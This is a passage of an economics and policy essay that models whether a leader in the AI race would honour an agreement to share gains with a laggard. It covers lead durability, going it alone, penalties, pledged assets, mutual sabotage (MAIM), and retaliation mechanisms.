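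| Head start | How fast investment responds | Gap closes | Gap widens, but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The length of the head start has almost no effect on whether the gap closes. It mainly affects how large the gap becomes if it doesn't close. A three-month lead could therefore be permanent, while a two-year lead could be shrinking to nothing. For an insurance agreement, the forces that widen or close the gap matter more than its current size.

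The percentages depend on which values Sytsma chose to include, so they aren't probabilities. The rate at which the technology gap changes by itself could be anywhere from −0.30 to +0.50 a year, with every value equally likely. About five eighths of that range is above zero, so most runs began with self-reinforcing AI research. These runs account for 1,942 of the 2,024 in which the gap reached 100-fold. By a rough calculation, the gap reached that size in 78% of the runs with self-reinforcing research and 5% of the others.

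The overall figure of 51% mostly reflects how often Sytsma assumed self-reinforcing research. The top of the range is uncertain because it rests on an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast, and on assumptions that half of this progress matters for the quality of AI and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. If rivals could copy more of the improvements than this, the limit would be lower. The comparison between 78% and 5% is more useful than the overall figure because it shows how much the durability of a lead could depend on whether AI research speeds itself up.

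Sytsma also tested what the follower could do in the runs that were heading for a 100-fold gap. Once the leader's income was five times its own, the follower tried to slow the leader down, for example by restricting the leader's access to advanced chips. The strongest package of measures kept the gap below 100-fold for the rest of the 20 years in 93% of cases without self-reinforcing research, but in only about 12% with it. Acting earlier helped. If the follower acted soon enough, the strongest measures prevented a 100-fold gap about a quarter of the time even when research was self-reinforcing.

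The chance of a reversal could therefore fall as a lead grows. Suppose two rivals with a β of 0.95 split evenly at a q of 5%, and then q unexpectedly drops to 1% and stays there. In the earlier table, the laggard's largest sustainable share drops from 50% to 18%, so the laggard would lose much of its guaranteed share just as it became less able to catch up. If the rivals can foresee such a drop, the leader expects less insurance in the future and may refuse an even split from the start.

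Several features of the model could make leads look too durable. Its parameters stay fixed for 20 years, and followers don't form alliances or try harder as they fall further behind. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, a gap that widens forever in the current model could instead settle at a very large but finite size. The assumption that AI can do every job may matter less, since Sytsma found that a decisive economic advantage remains possible without it.

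### Catching up is not enough

A leader may have no reason to share even if its rival will catch up. In Sytsma's model, the follower can draw level but never overtakes, because nothing in the equations pushes the gap past zero. The leader will therefore never need the follower's help, so it gains nothing by helping now. A promise to return the help later wouldn't persuade it either, since the follower would have no reason to keep that promise once the two were permanently level.

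The loss probability in the condition is the chance that the leader falls behind, and the speed at which technology spreads is weak evidence about that chance. If the follower catches up and each rival is then equally likely to take the next lead, the follower overtakes the leader only half the time. Some of what helps a follower catch up, such as copying published research, may also stop helping once it has nobody left to copy.

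For the same reason, we can't infer q from how many months one developer or country is behind another. If two companies stayed six months apart for a decade, q could be close to zero because the same one was always in front, or about 50% because they swapped places every other year. With logarithmic utility and the 90:10 split, rivals that swapped places that often would need a β of only about 0.54 to sustain an even split.

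A record of who led and when would be better evidence, provided that it measured leads in income rather than in test scores. Companies can take turns at the top of a benchmark, a standard test of what AI models can do, while one of them keeps most of the customers, chips and revenue. The agreement divides the gains from AI, so a leader that loses first place on a test but keeps its income doesn't yet need insurance.

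## What an AI leader would gain by going it alone

In the village model of Ligon and colleagues, a household that refuses to help its neighbours keeps its own harvest but loses their help, and it may also suffer a direct penalty such as social stigma. The household can't make going it alone more valuable, because its chances of good and bad harvests are the same inside the agreement and outside it, and the crop is too perishable to store.

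An AI leader might do much better on its own than the calculations based on the length of a lead suggest. Those calculations assumed that a leader that stopped paying its rival would lose its lead as often as before. But it could spend the money it saved on chips, research or weapons, and shut its rival out of its technology. If that made its lead permanent, it would no longer need insurance.

### The most a permanent leader would pay

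A simple illustration gives an upper limit on what such a leader would share. Suppose that two rivals who cooperate have a total of 1 to divide each year. A leader that leaves the agreement gets a fraction a of that total every year for ever. If it stays, it gives the laggard a share s and keeps 1 − s every year. It stays only if:

u(1 − s)/(1 − β) ≥ u(a)/(1 − β)

This simplifies to:

s ≤ 1 − a

The discount factor β and the utility function u drop out because the leader compares two constant incomes, and everyone prefers the larger one. A leader that could get 80% of the total by going it alone will give up at most 20%, however patient or cautious it is.

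The quantity 1 − a is how much more the two sides have in total when they cooperate than the leader could have alone. A permanent leader therefore shares nothing as insurance. It gives up a share only to keep the laggard's trade, research or other help, and gives up nothing if the laggard contributes nothing. The laggard may also have to accept less than the limit. If the laggard could get only 5% on its own, both sides would prefer cooperating to separating at any laggard's share between 5% and 20%.

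In Forethought's example, a is 1, because the winner alone would have the same 10,000 units that the rivals could divide under a deal. Cooperation would only have to add a little to make a useful promise possible. If it raised the total to 10,101 units, the winner could hand over 1% and still have 10,000. Even a promise that small would greatly improve both sides' prospects before the race.

The limit is lower still if the lead can change hands while the agreement lasts. Suppose any leader that stays in the agreement has a 5% chance of falling behind each year, the guaranteed share always goes to whoever is behind, and β is 0.95. The current leader can then expect to be ahead for about 67% of its discounted future. Even if the laggard's share were zero, the leader would average only 67% of the total, so it would rather leave and take a certain 80%. The chance of a reversal gives a leader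 a reason to pay the laggard when leaving wouldn't protect its lead. Here leaving does protect the lead, so the leader has a reason to leave before a reversal comes.

The rivals could fix this by promising today's leader 80% no matter who is ahead later. But if the other side took a lead that it could make permanent, it would want 80% too.

### When cooperation changes the rate of growth

The rivals' total might also grow faster or slower if they cooperate. Let the joint total grow at a rate g_joint and the leader's income alone at g_alone. With logarithmic utility, the leader's utility in year t is ln(1 − s) + g_joint × t if it stays and ln(a) + g_alone × t if it leaves. Multiplying each year's utility by β to the power t and adding up all the years gives a new limit:

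s ≤ 1 − a × exp(−(g_joint − g_alone) × β/(1 − β))

The factor β/(1 − β) is how many years ahead the leader looks, on average. It is 19 years when β is 0.95, so even a small difference in growth has time to build up. These illustrative figures assume that a leader going it alone would start with 80% of the joint total.

| Growth with cooperation, compared with going it alone | Largest share if β = 0.95 | Largest share if β = 0.9 | Largest share if β = 0.8 |
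|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points faster | 45% | 33% | 26% |
| 1 point faster | 34% | 27% | 23% |
| The same | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 point slower | 3% | 12% | 17% |
| 2 points slower | 0% | 4% | 13% |

Patience can reduce sharing here, although it always supported sharing in the earlier models. A more patient leader shares more if cooperation speeds up its growth, but less if it would grow faster alone. At a β of 0.95, the leader stops sharing once it would grow about 1.2 percentage points a year faster alone.

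The table assumes that the difference in growth lasts forever, which exaggerates its effect. If cooperation adds one point a year for only ten years, the largest share at a β of 0.95 is about 26% instead of 34%. But advanced AI could produce differences much larger than one or two points. The starting value of a would then matter less than whether the leader grows faster with its rival or without it.

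### The case that a leader could outgrow the world

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) is a speculative attempt to work out whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone.

Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative sizes. AI that can do all human work could break this pattern, because a country could use its output to build more AI systems and robots, which would produce still more output. Each doubling of the economy would then take less time than the last. If one country's economy is 50% larger than another's, it is 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of about 3%. If both follow the same accelerating path, that lead amounts to seven doublings once output doubles every two years, and the larger economy is 128 times the size of the other. Davidson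 acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much.

A leader that stops trading has to outgrow everyone else combined. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so a trading bloc of all the other countries, with 75%, would outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world. The United States and its allies together already produce slightly more than half. Forethought also points out that Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If AI increased American output eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would reach about 72%, and a similar rise would take China to about two thirds. The comparison with Britain is loose, since that period began long before the industrial revolution.

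A bloc with 51% of the world might hesitate to leave the other 49% behind, because doing so would show its own members how to do the same to each other. The same problem, joint exit, limits the size of insurance groups in villages. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

No country can make everything it needs. Making the most advanced chips requires machines from the Dutch company ASML, factories of the Taiwanese company TSMC, and many other suppliers. In Forethought's example, a sudden end to trade temporarily cuts every country's output to a third. A leader that had more than half of world output would still have more than half, and could outgrow the rest of the world once it recovered.

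The temporary loss gives the leader some reason to share only if it lasts for years. Suppose a leader with logarithmic utility and a β of 0.95 would get the whole joint total on its own after it recovered.

| How long output stays at a third | Largest share the leader would honour |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.5% |
| 1 year | 5% |
| 2 years | 10% |
| 5 years | 22% |
| 10 years | 36% |

If AI let the leader rebuild its suppliers' factories within months, its dependence on those suppliers would do little to protect the laggard. The leader might also avoid most of the loss from separating by doing it gradually. It could prepare to separate while still in the agreement, so a period of cooperation isn't good evidence that it will keep paying later.

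Space could then make the lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and the others would catch up technologically. But if it had claimed 90% of the solar system's resources by then, this wouldn't help them much. It is less clear that a country with 60% of output could take more than 60% of those resources, since the others would see what was happening and might claim their own.

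The United States is already far ahead in reaching space. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) reports that SpaceX launches nearly 80% of all payload sent into space. In a discussion for Forethought, Davidson and the researcher Avi Parrack discuss why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of global launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could use this to keep its rivals out of space. However, this lead belongs to SpaceX, so the government would need the company's cooperation to use it.

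A single company would find it harder to outgrow the world. Forethought estimates the world has about $400 trillion of factories, machines and other productive physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months before its rivals caught up on AI would have to double its capital every month to overtake everyone else. Davidson originally expected capital to double about once a year after AI could do all human work. He later decided the company would have much better AI than that by the time the race to build factories mattered. This made its success more plausible, but he would still bet against it.

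### The case that a leader needs partners

Davidson's main doubt is about technological diffusion, the spread of inventions from inventors to imitators. Copying something is usually easier than inventing it, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States during the twentieth century. AI can spread in the same way. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it included a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer a question, and the announcement made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train their models on the outputs of a model they pay to use, or take apart a robot or phone to copy it.

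A leader's AI could supply an enormous amount of thinking, but most of the workers, factories and raw materials needed to make it useful are in other countries. Forethought gives the example of American AI systems telling German workers how to build better robots in German factories. If several American companies compete for this business, the Germans may keep most of the gains, and the robots will be in Germany. The next generation of robots will then start out spread across the world too. A leader that wanted to prevent this would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales.

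Forethought concludes that the United States or China probably could outgrow the rest of the world if it led in AI, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop the technology from spreading. A small group that had seized power in a coup might make that effort. The United States and its allies might also do so against authoritarian countries by extending their controls on chip exports.

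Critics replied in published comments that the leader wouldn't need to try so hard. They argued that if AI made the leader's research 100 times faster, engineers elsewhere would still take months to understand and copy a new product, by which time it would be obsolete. Davidson answered that other countries would have AI to help them copy. One critic responded that during such rapid progress, AI six months behind the leader's might be about a hundred times less useful for research. Davidson accepted that copying could then be too slow. But he expected AI progress to slow eventually, which would let other countries get equally good AI. They might then have enough time to catch up if the physical economy still had years of fast growth ahead.

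They also disagreed about how much companies such as ASML could demand. Davidson thought that ASML could refuse a bad offer from the leader, wait six months and deal with the laggard instead. The critic expected the leader to buy the company, steal its designs or hire its suppliers. Davidson doubted this, because much of ASML's knowledge is in people's heads or on computers with no internet connection, and its factories contain many years of its suppliers' output. He was more troubled by the critic's point that ASML would have no other customer to wait for if the leader could stop anyone else from building comparable AI for years, perhaps by sabotage.

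Both sides rely on guesses about technologies that don't exist yet. The critics' argument is stronger if one country controls a very fast advance, and Davidson's is stronger if several suppliers sell similar AI or if robots take years to build. But even if Davidson is right, the leader may need partners without needing its rival. If the United States can get chips from Taiwan, machines from the Netherlands and robots from Germany, its dependence on those countries limits what it can take from them but gives it little reason to pay China. The laggard can demand only as much as the leader would lose by replacing it with the next best partner.

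The laggard's position probably also weakens over time. Human workers and existing factories are most valuable before robots can replace them, so a may start well below 1 and rise later. Giving the laggard a 20% share could then benefit the leader for years, until a passed 80%.

### Wealth or power

The value of a also depends on what the leader wants. Davidson asks whether a country could get a larger share of world output, which isn't the same as getting more output. Banning sales of AI to other countries would make the United States poorer, at least for a time, and everyone else even poorer.

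If a leader cares about how much it has, the lost trade would make going it alone less attractive, which would help keep a below 1. This wouldn't apply if it cares about its share of the world, because shares always add up to 100% and cooperation can't increase that total. If such a leader could reach 99% on its own and stay there, going it alone would lose it at most 1% in the long run, even if trade would have made both countries ten times richer. A state that sees AI as a contest for power is therefore a much worse insurer than one that wants prosperity.

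Economic size may not be enough to win that contest. Another critic pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, but the United States can't dominate Russia because it has nuclear weapons. Davidson replied that a large enough economic lead would probably produce the technology to overcome that deterrent.

### Saving instead of sharing

A leader that can't make its lead permanent may still be able to insure itself by saving. In Kocherlakota's coin-toss example, the good is perishable and the lucky party will hand over at most 36% of it. Suppose instead that a party that leaves the sharing arrangement can store the good without loss, while the parties store nothing as long as they share. In an illustrative calculation, a lucky party that leaves would save about 10% of its first win. This raises the value of leaving from 1.5 to about 1.565 and lowers the most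 the lucky party will hand over to about 20%.

Bulow and Rogoff (1989) go further in *Sovereign Debt: Is to Forgive to Forget?*. They argue that, under fairly general conditions, loans to small countries have to rest on direct sanctions, because a country's wish to keep a reputation for repaying isn't enough.

The same reasoning applies to insurance. Suppose a leader owes 10 units now, and the help it can expect later, minus its own later payments, would cost 8 units at a fair price from someone else. The leader can keep the 10, buy the same protection for 8, and have 2 left over. In an agreement between two rivals, one side's expected gain at fair prices is the other's expected loss, so one of them will usually do better by leaving.

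An AI leader would find this protection hard to buy. Ligon and colleagues set the argument aside for villages because they didn't think farmers had access to accounts that pay out when a harvest fails. A superpower has good access to financial markets, but anyone insuring it against losing the AI race would have to be about as rich as the winner and keep the promise to pay. A more realistic option is ordinary saving, in which the leader builds up chips, robots, energy supplies or foreign investments. These would help only if its rival couldn't seize them or make them worthless after overtaking it.

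Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2000), in *Mutual Insurance, Individual Savings and Limited Commitment*, found that better storage can make the parties to an agreement better or worse off. Savings help them through periods when everyone is poor, but a party with a large store has less to fear from being alone, so it matters who holds the savings. Ligon and colleagues explain that a party likely to be tempted to leave can place some of its wealth with the others as a kind of bond. A reserve of chips would make it easier for the AI leader to leave if it were on the leader's own territory, but could make it harder if the laggard held it.

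### Shares that make the laggard stronger

The laggard could also use its guaranteed share to buy chips, train better models and overtake the leader. Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, studied the same problem for a ruler who can share power with an opposition that might revolt. Power-sharing deals often give the opposition ministries, territory or places in the army, all of which help it fight. In 1979, an agreement in Chad divided the presidency, the vice presidency and the defence ministry among the three main warring parties. The defence minister used his troops to attack the government, and won in 1982.

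In Paine's model, a revolt destroys a fraction μ of everything the two sides could have had. If the opposition would otherwise revolt, the ruler shares power only if:

(increase in the opposition's chance of winning) × (1 − μ) ≤ μ

Suppose a revolt would destroy 10% of the total and the opposition would have a 20% chance of winning. A ruler who refuses to share power has an 80% chance of keeping the remaining 90%, which is worth 72% of the total. If sharing power raises the opposition's chance to 30%, the opposition can then demand 27%. That leaves the ruler 73%, so the ruler shares. If sharing raises the chance to 35%, the ruler would keep only 68.5%, and so prefers to fight.

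Both sides could do better than fighting if the opposition could promise not to use its new strength to demand more. It can't, so here the weaker side's inability to commit prevents a deal. An AI laggard would have the same difficulty. Suppose a leader could get 80% by leaving today, but a year of sharing would strengthen the laggard so much that the leader could then get only 70% by leaving. If the leader expects the laggard to bargain it down to 70%, it will leave today, because even if it kept everything during the first year, its discounted average with a β of 0.95 would be only 71.5%.

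The rivals could try to share in a way that doesn't shift power. Paine distinguishes power sharing from concessions such as higher public-sector wages or subsidies. An AI leader might similarly offer medicines and consumer goods but not chips or the means to run its best models. It would be hard to keep a large share from shifting power, because a country that receives free goods can spend more of its own money on AI.

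A share that doesn't threaten the leader also leaves the laggard less able to defend it. In an extension of the model, the ruler sometimes gets a chance to cancel the deal, and a stronger opposition can block this more often. Giving the opposition more power can then make the deal worth accepting, as long as the ruler will still sign. A laggard would want enough strength to protect its share, and the leader would have to believe that the laggard couldn't use that strength to take more.

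*Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics* (Luo 2023) examines whether such a balance can last when the ruler gets repeated chances to take more power. This depends on how powerful the ruler could become. If it could become almost unbeatable, it will, because it can then keep the peace while giving the opposition little. If it could never become very powerful, it also takes all the power it can get, since it can still give the opposition enough afterwards to prevent a fight. In between, taking everything would lead to a fight, because the ruler couldn't offer the opposition enough to prevent one. The ruler may then stop at a lower limit, beyond which the opposition would fight.

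An AI leader within reach of a decisive strategic advantage is like the ruler who could become almost unbeatable, so no agreed limit would hold at that point. Before then, rivals might be able to sustain a limit on how far ahead either can get. Forethought suggests a similar arrangement, in which the rivals grow in proportion so that no single breach is decisive. The rivals would need to see each other's capabilities. They would also need to agree on one limit, since Luo found that several can be self-enforcing under the same conditions. Unless the ruler's possible power is fairly low, mutual suspicion can cause a fight even when one of these limits would have kept the peace.

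## Penalties, pledged assets and retaliation

A leader that has a permanent advantage and doesn't need the laggard's help will share only if breaking the agreement carries a direct penalty, P. This could be anything from sanctions or sabotage to the loss of assets that the laggard holds. With the penalty subtracted from the value of leaving, the participation constraint is:

u(c) + β × (value of staying) ≥ u(y) + β × V_aut − P

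Ligon and colleagues proved that a large enough penalty makes full insurance possible at any discount factor, even zero. A party with a discount factor of zero cares only about today, so it stays in the agreement if the penalty is at least as large as what it would give up now. In Kocherlakota's coin-toss example, a lucky party that splits the prize evenly gives up 0.293 in utility, so the penalty must be at least 0.293. With a discount factor of 0.5, the party also values future insurance, and a penalty of 0.086 is enough.

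A permanent leader needs a bigger penalty, because it would give up 0.293 every period and never get anything back. To sustain an even split, a one-off penalty must be at least 0.586 if β is 0.5, and at least 5.86 if β is 0.95. Patience makes sharing harder here, since a patient leader gives more weight to the future payments it would avoid by defecting. A penalty that recurs every period needs to be only 0.293 each time, however patient the leader is. Temporary sanctions therefore deter a permanent leader much less than the permanent loss of something it uses every year.

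Fairly mild penalties may be enough in villages. Ligon and colleagues fitted the model without memory to their three Indian villages with β set to zero, so the penalty had to account for all the sharing. The model fit best with a penalty equivalent to losing 11% to 14% of a year's consumption, but that penalty also stands in for any future insurance the household would lose.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could credibly promise not to use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten its adversaries' survival. In their model, an aggressive state keeps this promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as its gain from dominance. This condition is hard to meet because a penalty that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. They call this the power shift problem. A damaged reputation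 is a weak penalty even at home, since voters may not mind their government breaking a promise to an adversary.

A state's willingness to accept a penalty also reveals little about its intentions. If refusing would provoke an attack, an aggressive state will usually accept the same terms as a peaceful one and wait until it is strong enough to break them. The laggard therefore has to rely on the penalty itself to deter a breach.

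### What a small risk of ruin can achieve

In Forethought's 10,000-to-1 example, winning has a utility of 4 and losing has a utility of 0. Suppose the winner has promised the loser a share s, and that breaking this promise carries a probability π of losing everything, which would leave the winner with 1 unit. Breaking the promise is then worth 4(1 − π) on average, and keeping it is worth 4 + log₁₀(1 − s). The winner keeps it as long as:

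s ≤ 1 − 10^(−4π)

The table gives the largest share the leader would honour under this formula and under the equivalent formulas for less risk-averse leaders. A leader with linear utility cares only about the average number of units it ends up with. All the figures are illustrative.

| Risk of ruin after a breach (π) | Linear utility | Square-root utility | Logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|---|
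| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 8.8% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 37% |
| 7.5% | 7.5% | 14% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 36% | 84% |

With logarithmic utility, a risk of successful retaliation of about 7.5% is enough to sustain an even split, even though the leader would probably get away with a breach. The risk would be 7.5% if, for example, the laggard detected half of all breaches, responded to 60% of those it detected, and succeeded in a quarter of its responses.

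The leader will also give up more if it doubts that a breach would succeed. If it thinks a breach has a 10% chance of backfiring and ruining it, it will give up as much as 60%, even if nobody has threatened it. Patell and Guest likewise expect promises of restraint to be easier to believe when nobody is sure whether a decisive advantage is possible or who would get it.

The punishment has this effect only if it is ruinous. With logarithmic utility, if the punishment would leave the leader with 1,000 units instead of 1, a 7.5% risk supports a share of only about 16%, and an even split would need a risk of about 30%.

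### How much states and companies fear ruin

Companies are probably closer to the linear column. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models AI firms that maximise their expected profits. A shareholder who owns stock in several AI companies also has little reason to mind which of them wins. But a company that maximises expected profits wouldn't want insurance. A founder whose wealth and influence depend on one company might be much more cautious.

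A state can't spread its risks in this way, and its leaders may see losing everything as the end of the country. Delaney argues in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, so a democratic government should prefer a settlement to a gamble. But he also considers the possibility that hawks see backing down as weakness, or that the government wants power enough to accept the danger.

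States therefore seem likely to be more cautious than companies, but basing an agreement on the logarithmic column is still risky. If the laggard demands 50% because it expects a 7.5% risk to deter the leader, but the leader has square-root utility, the leader will break the agreement. The leader would keep an agreement at 14% under either utility function.

### Would anyone carry out the punishment?

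In the formula the penalty is automatic, but someone usually has to impose it. Suppose the laggard can launch a strike with a 7.5% chance of success. If it succeeds, the laggard takes all 10,000 units and the leader has 1. If it fails, the laggard has 1 unit. A leader with logarithmic utility would honour an even split if it were certain that the laggard would respond to any breach with this strike.

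Suppose the leader breaks the agreement and offers the laggard 2 units not to strike. Striking is worth 0.075 × 4 = 0.3 in utility to the laggard, and 2 units are worth 0.301, so the laggard accepts. The weapon therefore protects only 2 units if the laggard can decide after the breach whether to retaliate, compared with 5,000 if retaliation is automatic.

An agreement can't enforce itself if the injured party wouldn't choose to punish a breach once it had happened. It needs an enforcer, meaning a person, institution or machine that will impose the penalty whether or not the injured party still wants it to. Ligon and colleagues assume that a penalty such as social stigma follows a breach, and leave open who or what would impose it.

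One solution is to choose punishments that benefit the punisher. In Ligon and colleagues' answer to renegotiation, for example, the innocent party takes the guilty one back on worse terms. If an AI leader broke its agreement with a laggard, the laggard could keep assets the leader had pledged, and would gladly do so. Destroying the leader's data centres is less attractive, because the laggard gains no chips and risks a war.

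A reward for punishing breaches has to come from something the leader can't take back. It also gives the punisher a reason to allege breaches that never happened, so the rivals would need to agree on evidence that neither could fake.

The table sorts the main proposals by who would make the offender pay.

| Proposal | Who imposes the cost | Does it need an enforcer? |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced growth | The other rival, by speeding up | No, if speeding up is its best response |
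| Mutual sabotage | The other rival, by attacking | No, if it would rather attack than accept the breach |
| Merged functions | Nobody, since the offender loses what the two sides ran together | No |
| Pledged assets | Whoever holds them, by keeping them | Only if a third party holds them |
| AI systems that bind their own side | The offender's own machines | Yes, one inside each country or company |
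| Joint enforcer | An independent force | Yes |

### Balanced growth

Forethought proposes that rivals growing in proportion to each other answer small breaches with small retaliations. For example, if one side expanded its computing power too fast, the other could expand too or hold back part of what it owed. A small retaliation is more believable than a threat of war because it does less harm to the side that carries it out.

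Forethought compares this to arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites and inspections to check that the other was keeping to limits on nuclear weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also limited missile defences, so that both countries would stay vulnerable to retaliation. AI rivals might similarly each give the other a way to disable their own systems.

Fudenberg and Koh show the importance of detecting a breach quickly. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a slower, steady pace. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. They can agree to keep pace with safety research, and each can threaten to race at full speed if it finds the other cheating. Each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, because companies develop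 models internally before releasing them.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a firm developing at full speed raises its own profits at a rate of 40% a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 30%. Safety research advances at half that speed, and the firms discount future profits at 15% a year. The longest delay at which they can keep to the slower pace then depends on the yearly risk of disaster once they get ahead of safety research.

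| Yearly risk of disaster | Longest delay that sustains the slower pace |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None, since both firms prefer racing |
| 6% | 8 months |
| 10% | 3 years and 4 months |
| 20% or more | Any delay |

At a 6% risk, a firm that raced in secret for more than eight months would gain more from its head start than it would lose in the race that followed. Its rival could never catch up, because both would then be developing at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could detect secret racing sooner by letting an outside evaluator track their internal work.

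In this model, nobody has to enforce the threat over the middle range of risks, because racing is the injured firm's best response to a breach. However, the firms hold back because they fear a disaster, and a leader that faced no such danger would have less reason to hold back. Forethought worries most about secrecy, since a rival might be able to hide the technologies it needed to break away. Once that rival had a decisive advantage, the other side's small retaliations would no longer matter.

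### Mutual sabotage

In 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a harsher form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one country tried to build superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities, its rivals would sabotage the project before it could succeed. Delaney ranks the rivals' options by severity. The mildest are cyberattacks and covert damage to power supplies. Missile strikes on data centres are more severe, and the most severe are nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would destroy electronics across a continent.

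Delaney breaks the argument into three steps, with the United States ahead and China behind. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China's attacks would delay American AI by at least six months and, if they did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three steps hold.

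A delay is a much smaller penalty than ruin. Suppose, with Delaney's first two estimates as a rough guide, that a breach has a 42% chance of causing a six-month delay, during which the leader has only the 10 units it started with. A leader with a β of 0.95 would then share at most about 7% with logarithmic utility, and about 1% with linear utility. A longer delay, or a serious danger of nuclear war, would support a larger share.

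China might also decide not to attack, for fear of the United States' response. Delaney adds that AI projects have no clear threshold at which an attack becomes necessary, so a leader could expand in small steps, none alarming enough to justify a war. But the laggard could begin with minor attacks to show the leader what it won't tolerate, without committing itself to a major attack.

A missed payment would be a much clearer signal than a large training run, but by the time a payment is due, the leader may already be too strong to sabotage. The laggard would therefore have to detect the leader's preparations in time and respond to them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) makes it a key condition that rivals can detect and stop some level of AI progress before it leads to anything more dangerous. Critics of MAIM point out that the United States and China are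 probably only months apart, which makes a decisive lead less likely. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that a country whose AI could do all of its AI research might turn even a short lead into a huge one. That would also leave its rival very little time to act.

The threat may weaken even before then. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI projects could become very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks. Rivals could then threaten each other only with missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. A leader could deliberately stay vulnerable to make its promises believable. Delaney's suggestions for those who favour MAIM include building data centres far from cities and military sites, and stopping short of the strongest cybersecurity.

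*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why the comparison with nuclear weapons fails once one side has won the AI race. After a nuclear first strike, some of the enemy's missiles may survive. If retaliation is the only downside and the strike has an even chance of working, the prize must be at least as large as the damage from retaliation for the strike to be worthwhile. If the chance is only 10%, the prize must be nine times as large. The loser of an AI race may have nothing left to retaliate with, though Delaney points out that it might still have nuclear weapons, because even superintelligence could struggle to disable all of them. That threat would be severe, but the loser might be unwilling to carry it out over a missed payment.

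### Merged functions

Rivals could also depend on each other, so that a breach would hurt the one that commits it. Forethought cites the European Union, whose early members gradually merged their trade policy and competition rules, and in many cases their currencies, partly to make conflict harder to imagine. It also mentions Goldstein and Salib's proposal that major powers develop frontier AI together.

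The penalty here is the cost of replacing whatever the two sides ran jointly, plus any lost trade. No one has to decide to impose it, so the offender can't talk its rival out of it. But a leader can reduce the penalty in advance by secretly building replacements, so each side would have to watch for duplicate factories, data centres and research teams as well as open breaches.

As with lost trade, the penalty shrinks if AI can quickly rebuild what is missing. In joint AI development, one partner might also copy the finished system and leave with it, so the partners would need to control the computers that ran the system as well as share the research.

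### Pledged assets

A pledge is simpler, because the leader gives up control of something valuable before it has a chance to cheat. Suppose the leader would lose a fraction k of the total if it broke the agreement and would keep the rest. It would then compare a certain 1 − s with a certain 1 − k, so the largest share it would honour is:

s ≤ k

The leader's attitude to risk makes no difference. A pledge worth 10% of the total supports a 10% share.

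Pledging current assets can therefore secure only a small share of future wealth. In Forethought's example, a country that pledged all 10 of its current units would be risking only 0.1% of the 10,000 it hoped to win. The pledge has to grow with the leader's economy, or consist of something that AI doesn't make more abundant. Patell and Guest suggest historical artefacts, though a government seems unlikely to give up half the world to recover them.

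But even a small pledge can be valuable to a loser that receives it. If the laggard collected the leader's 10 units after a breach, it would have 11 units instead of 1. With even odds and logarithmic utility, each side would then value the race beforehand as much as a guaranteed payoff of about 330 units, up from 100. The leader would still break its promise, but the loser would have some insurance. If the holder destroyed the assets instead, the leader's penalty would be the same but the loser would get nothing from the pledge.

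Patell and Guest examine escrow, in which a third party holds the pledged assets. If the holder returns the assets on a fixed date, the leader can wait until then and break its promise. They suggest that the United States could instead keep many of its AI chips indefinitely in a country it doesn't control, and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. A leader that depended on those chips for 20% of its income would have a reason to keep a promise to share up to 20%.

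The rivals would have to check how many chips the leader had elsewhere, because the pledge becomes a weaker deterrent as the leader builds replacements at home. They would also need clear evidence of a breach before the host acted.

A leader with a decisive advantage might take its pledged assets back by force, and a reserve that it can recover this way is in effect part of its own savings. Patell and Guest think that retaking the assets would be harder if the holder could destroy them at the first sign of an attack, since the leader would then have to overpower its rival and the holder at the same time. The assets are also safer with a holder that the leader has some other reason not to attack.

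### AI systems that bind their own side

Forethought suggests that rivals could get around the problem of an unwilling punisher by putting AI systems in charge of retaliation and designing them to retaliate even when it no longer served any purpose. It compares this to Dead Hand, a Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, but expects that AI can match its response to the size of the breach. Each side could also install AI systems that would damage its own assets if it broke the agreement.

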